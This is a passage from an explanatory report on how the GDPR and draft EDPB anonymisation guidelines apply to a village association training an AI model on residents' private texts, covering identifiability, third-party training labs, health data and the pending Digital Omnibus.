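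That reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for the village assistant, because its intended users know one another. Under the draft, simply reading a document counts as a means of identification, and that is all a neighbor needs to do. The association also can't rely on the neighbors' lack of interest, since the EDPB warns that motives are hard to assess and may change. A signed promise not to identify anyone helps only as a supplement to technical measures, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contract as equivalent to a legal ban.

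Having another organization train the model doesn't avoid the problem. If a university lab trains it on the association's instructions, the data are as personal for the lab as for the association. If the lab works for its own purposes and can't identify anyone, coded texts may be anonymous in its hands, unless it is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who can identify people. Likewise, a lab that plans to publish the trained weights has to consider that a villager may download them.

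The association should therefore assume that any model trained on residents' private texts is personal data. This doesn't forbid the model, but the association needs a legal basis, must document what it does, and must respect people's rights over their data. Health data need a further exemption, such as explicit consent. The Opinion cites a court ruling that one sensitive item can bring a whole collection under the stricter rule if the items can't be separated when they are collected. That is another reason to keep the clinic messages apart from the oral histories.

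Parts of this law are unsettled. The guidelines are a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until October 30 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The EU is also negotiating the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data while making AI training easier. Critics call the training provision a blanket permission, and Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) found that the camps in the European Parliament still disagreed widely. If the member states' position prevails, companies may find it easier to justify training on personal data, but a villager recognizable to neighbors will still count as identifiable.
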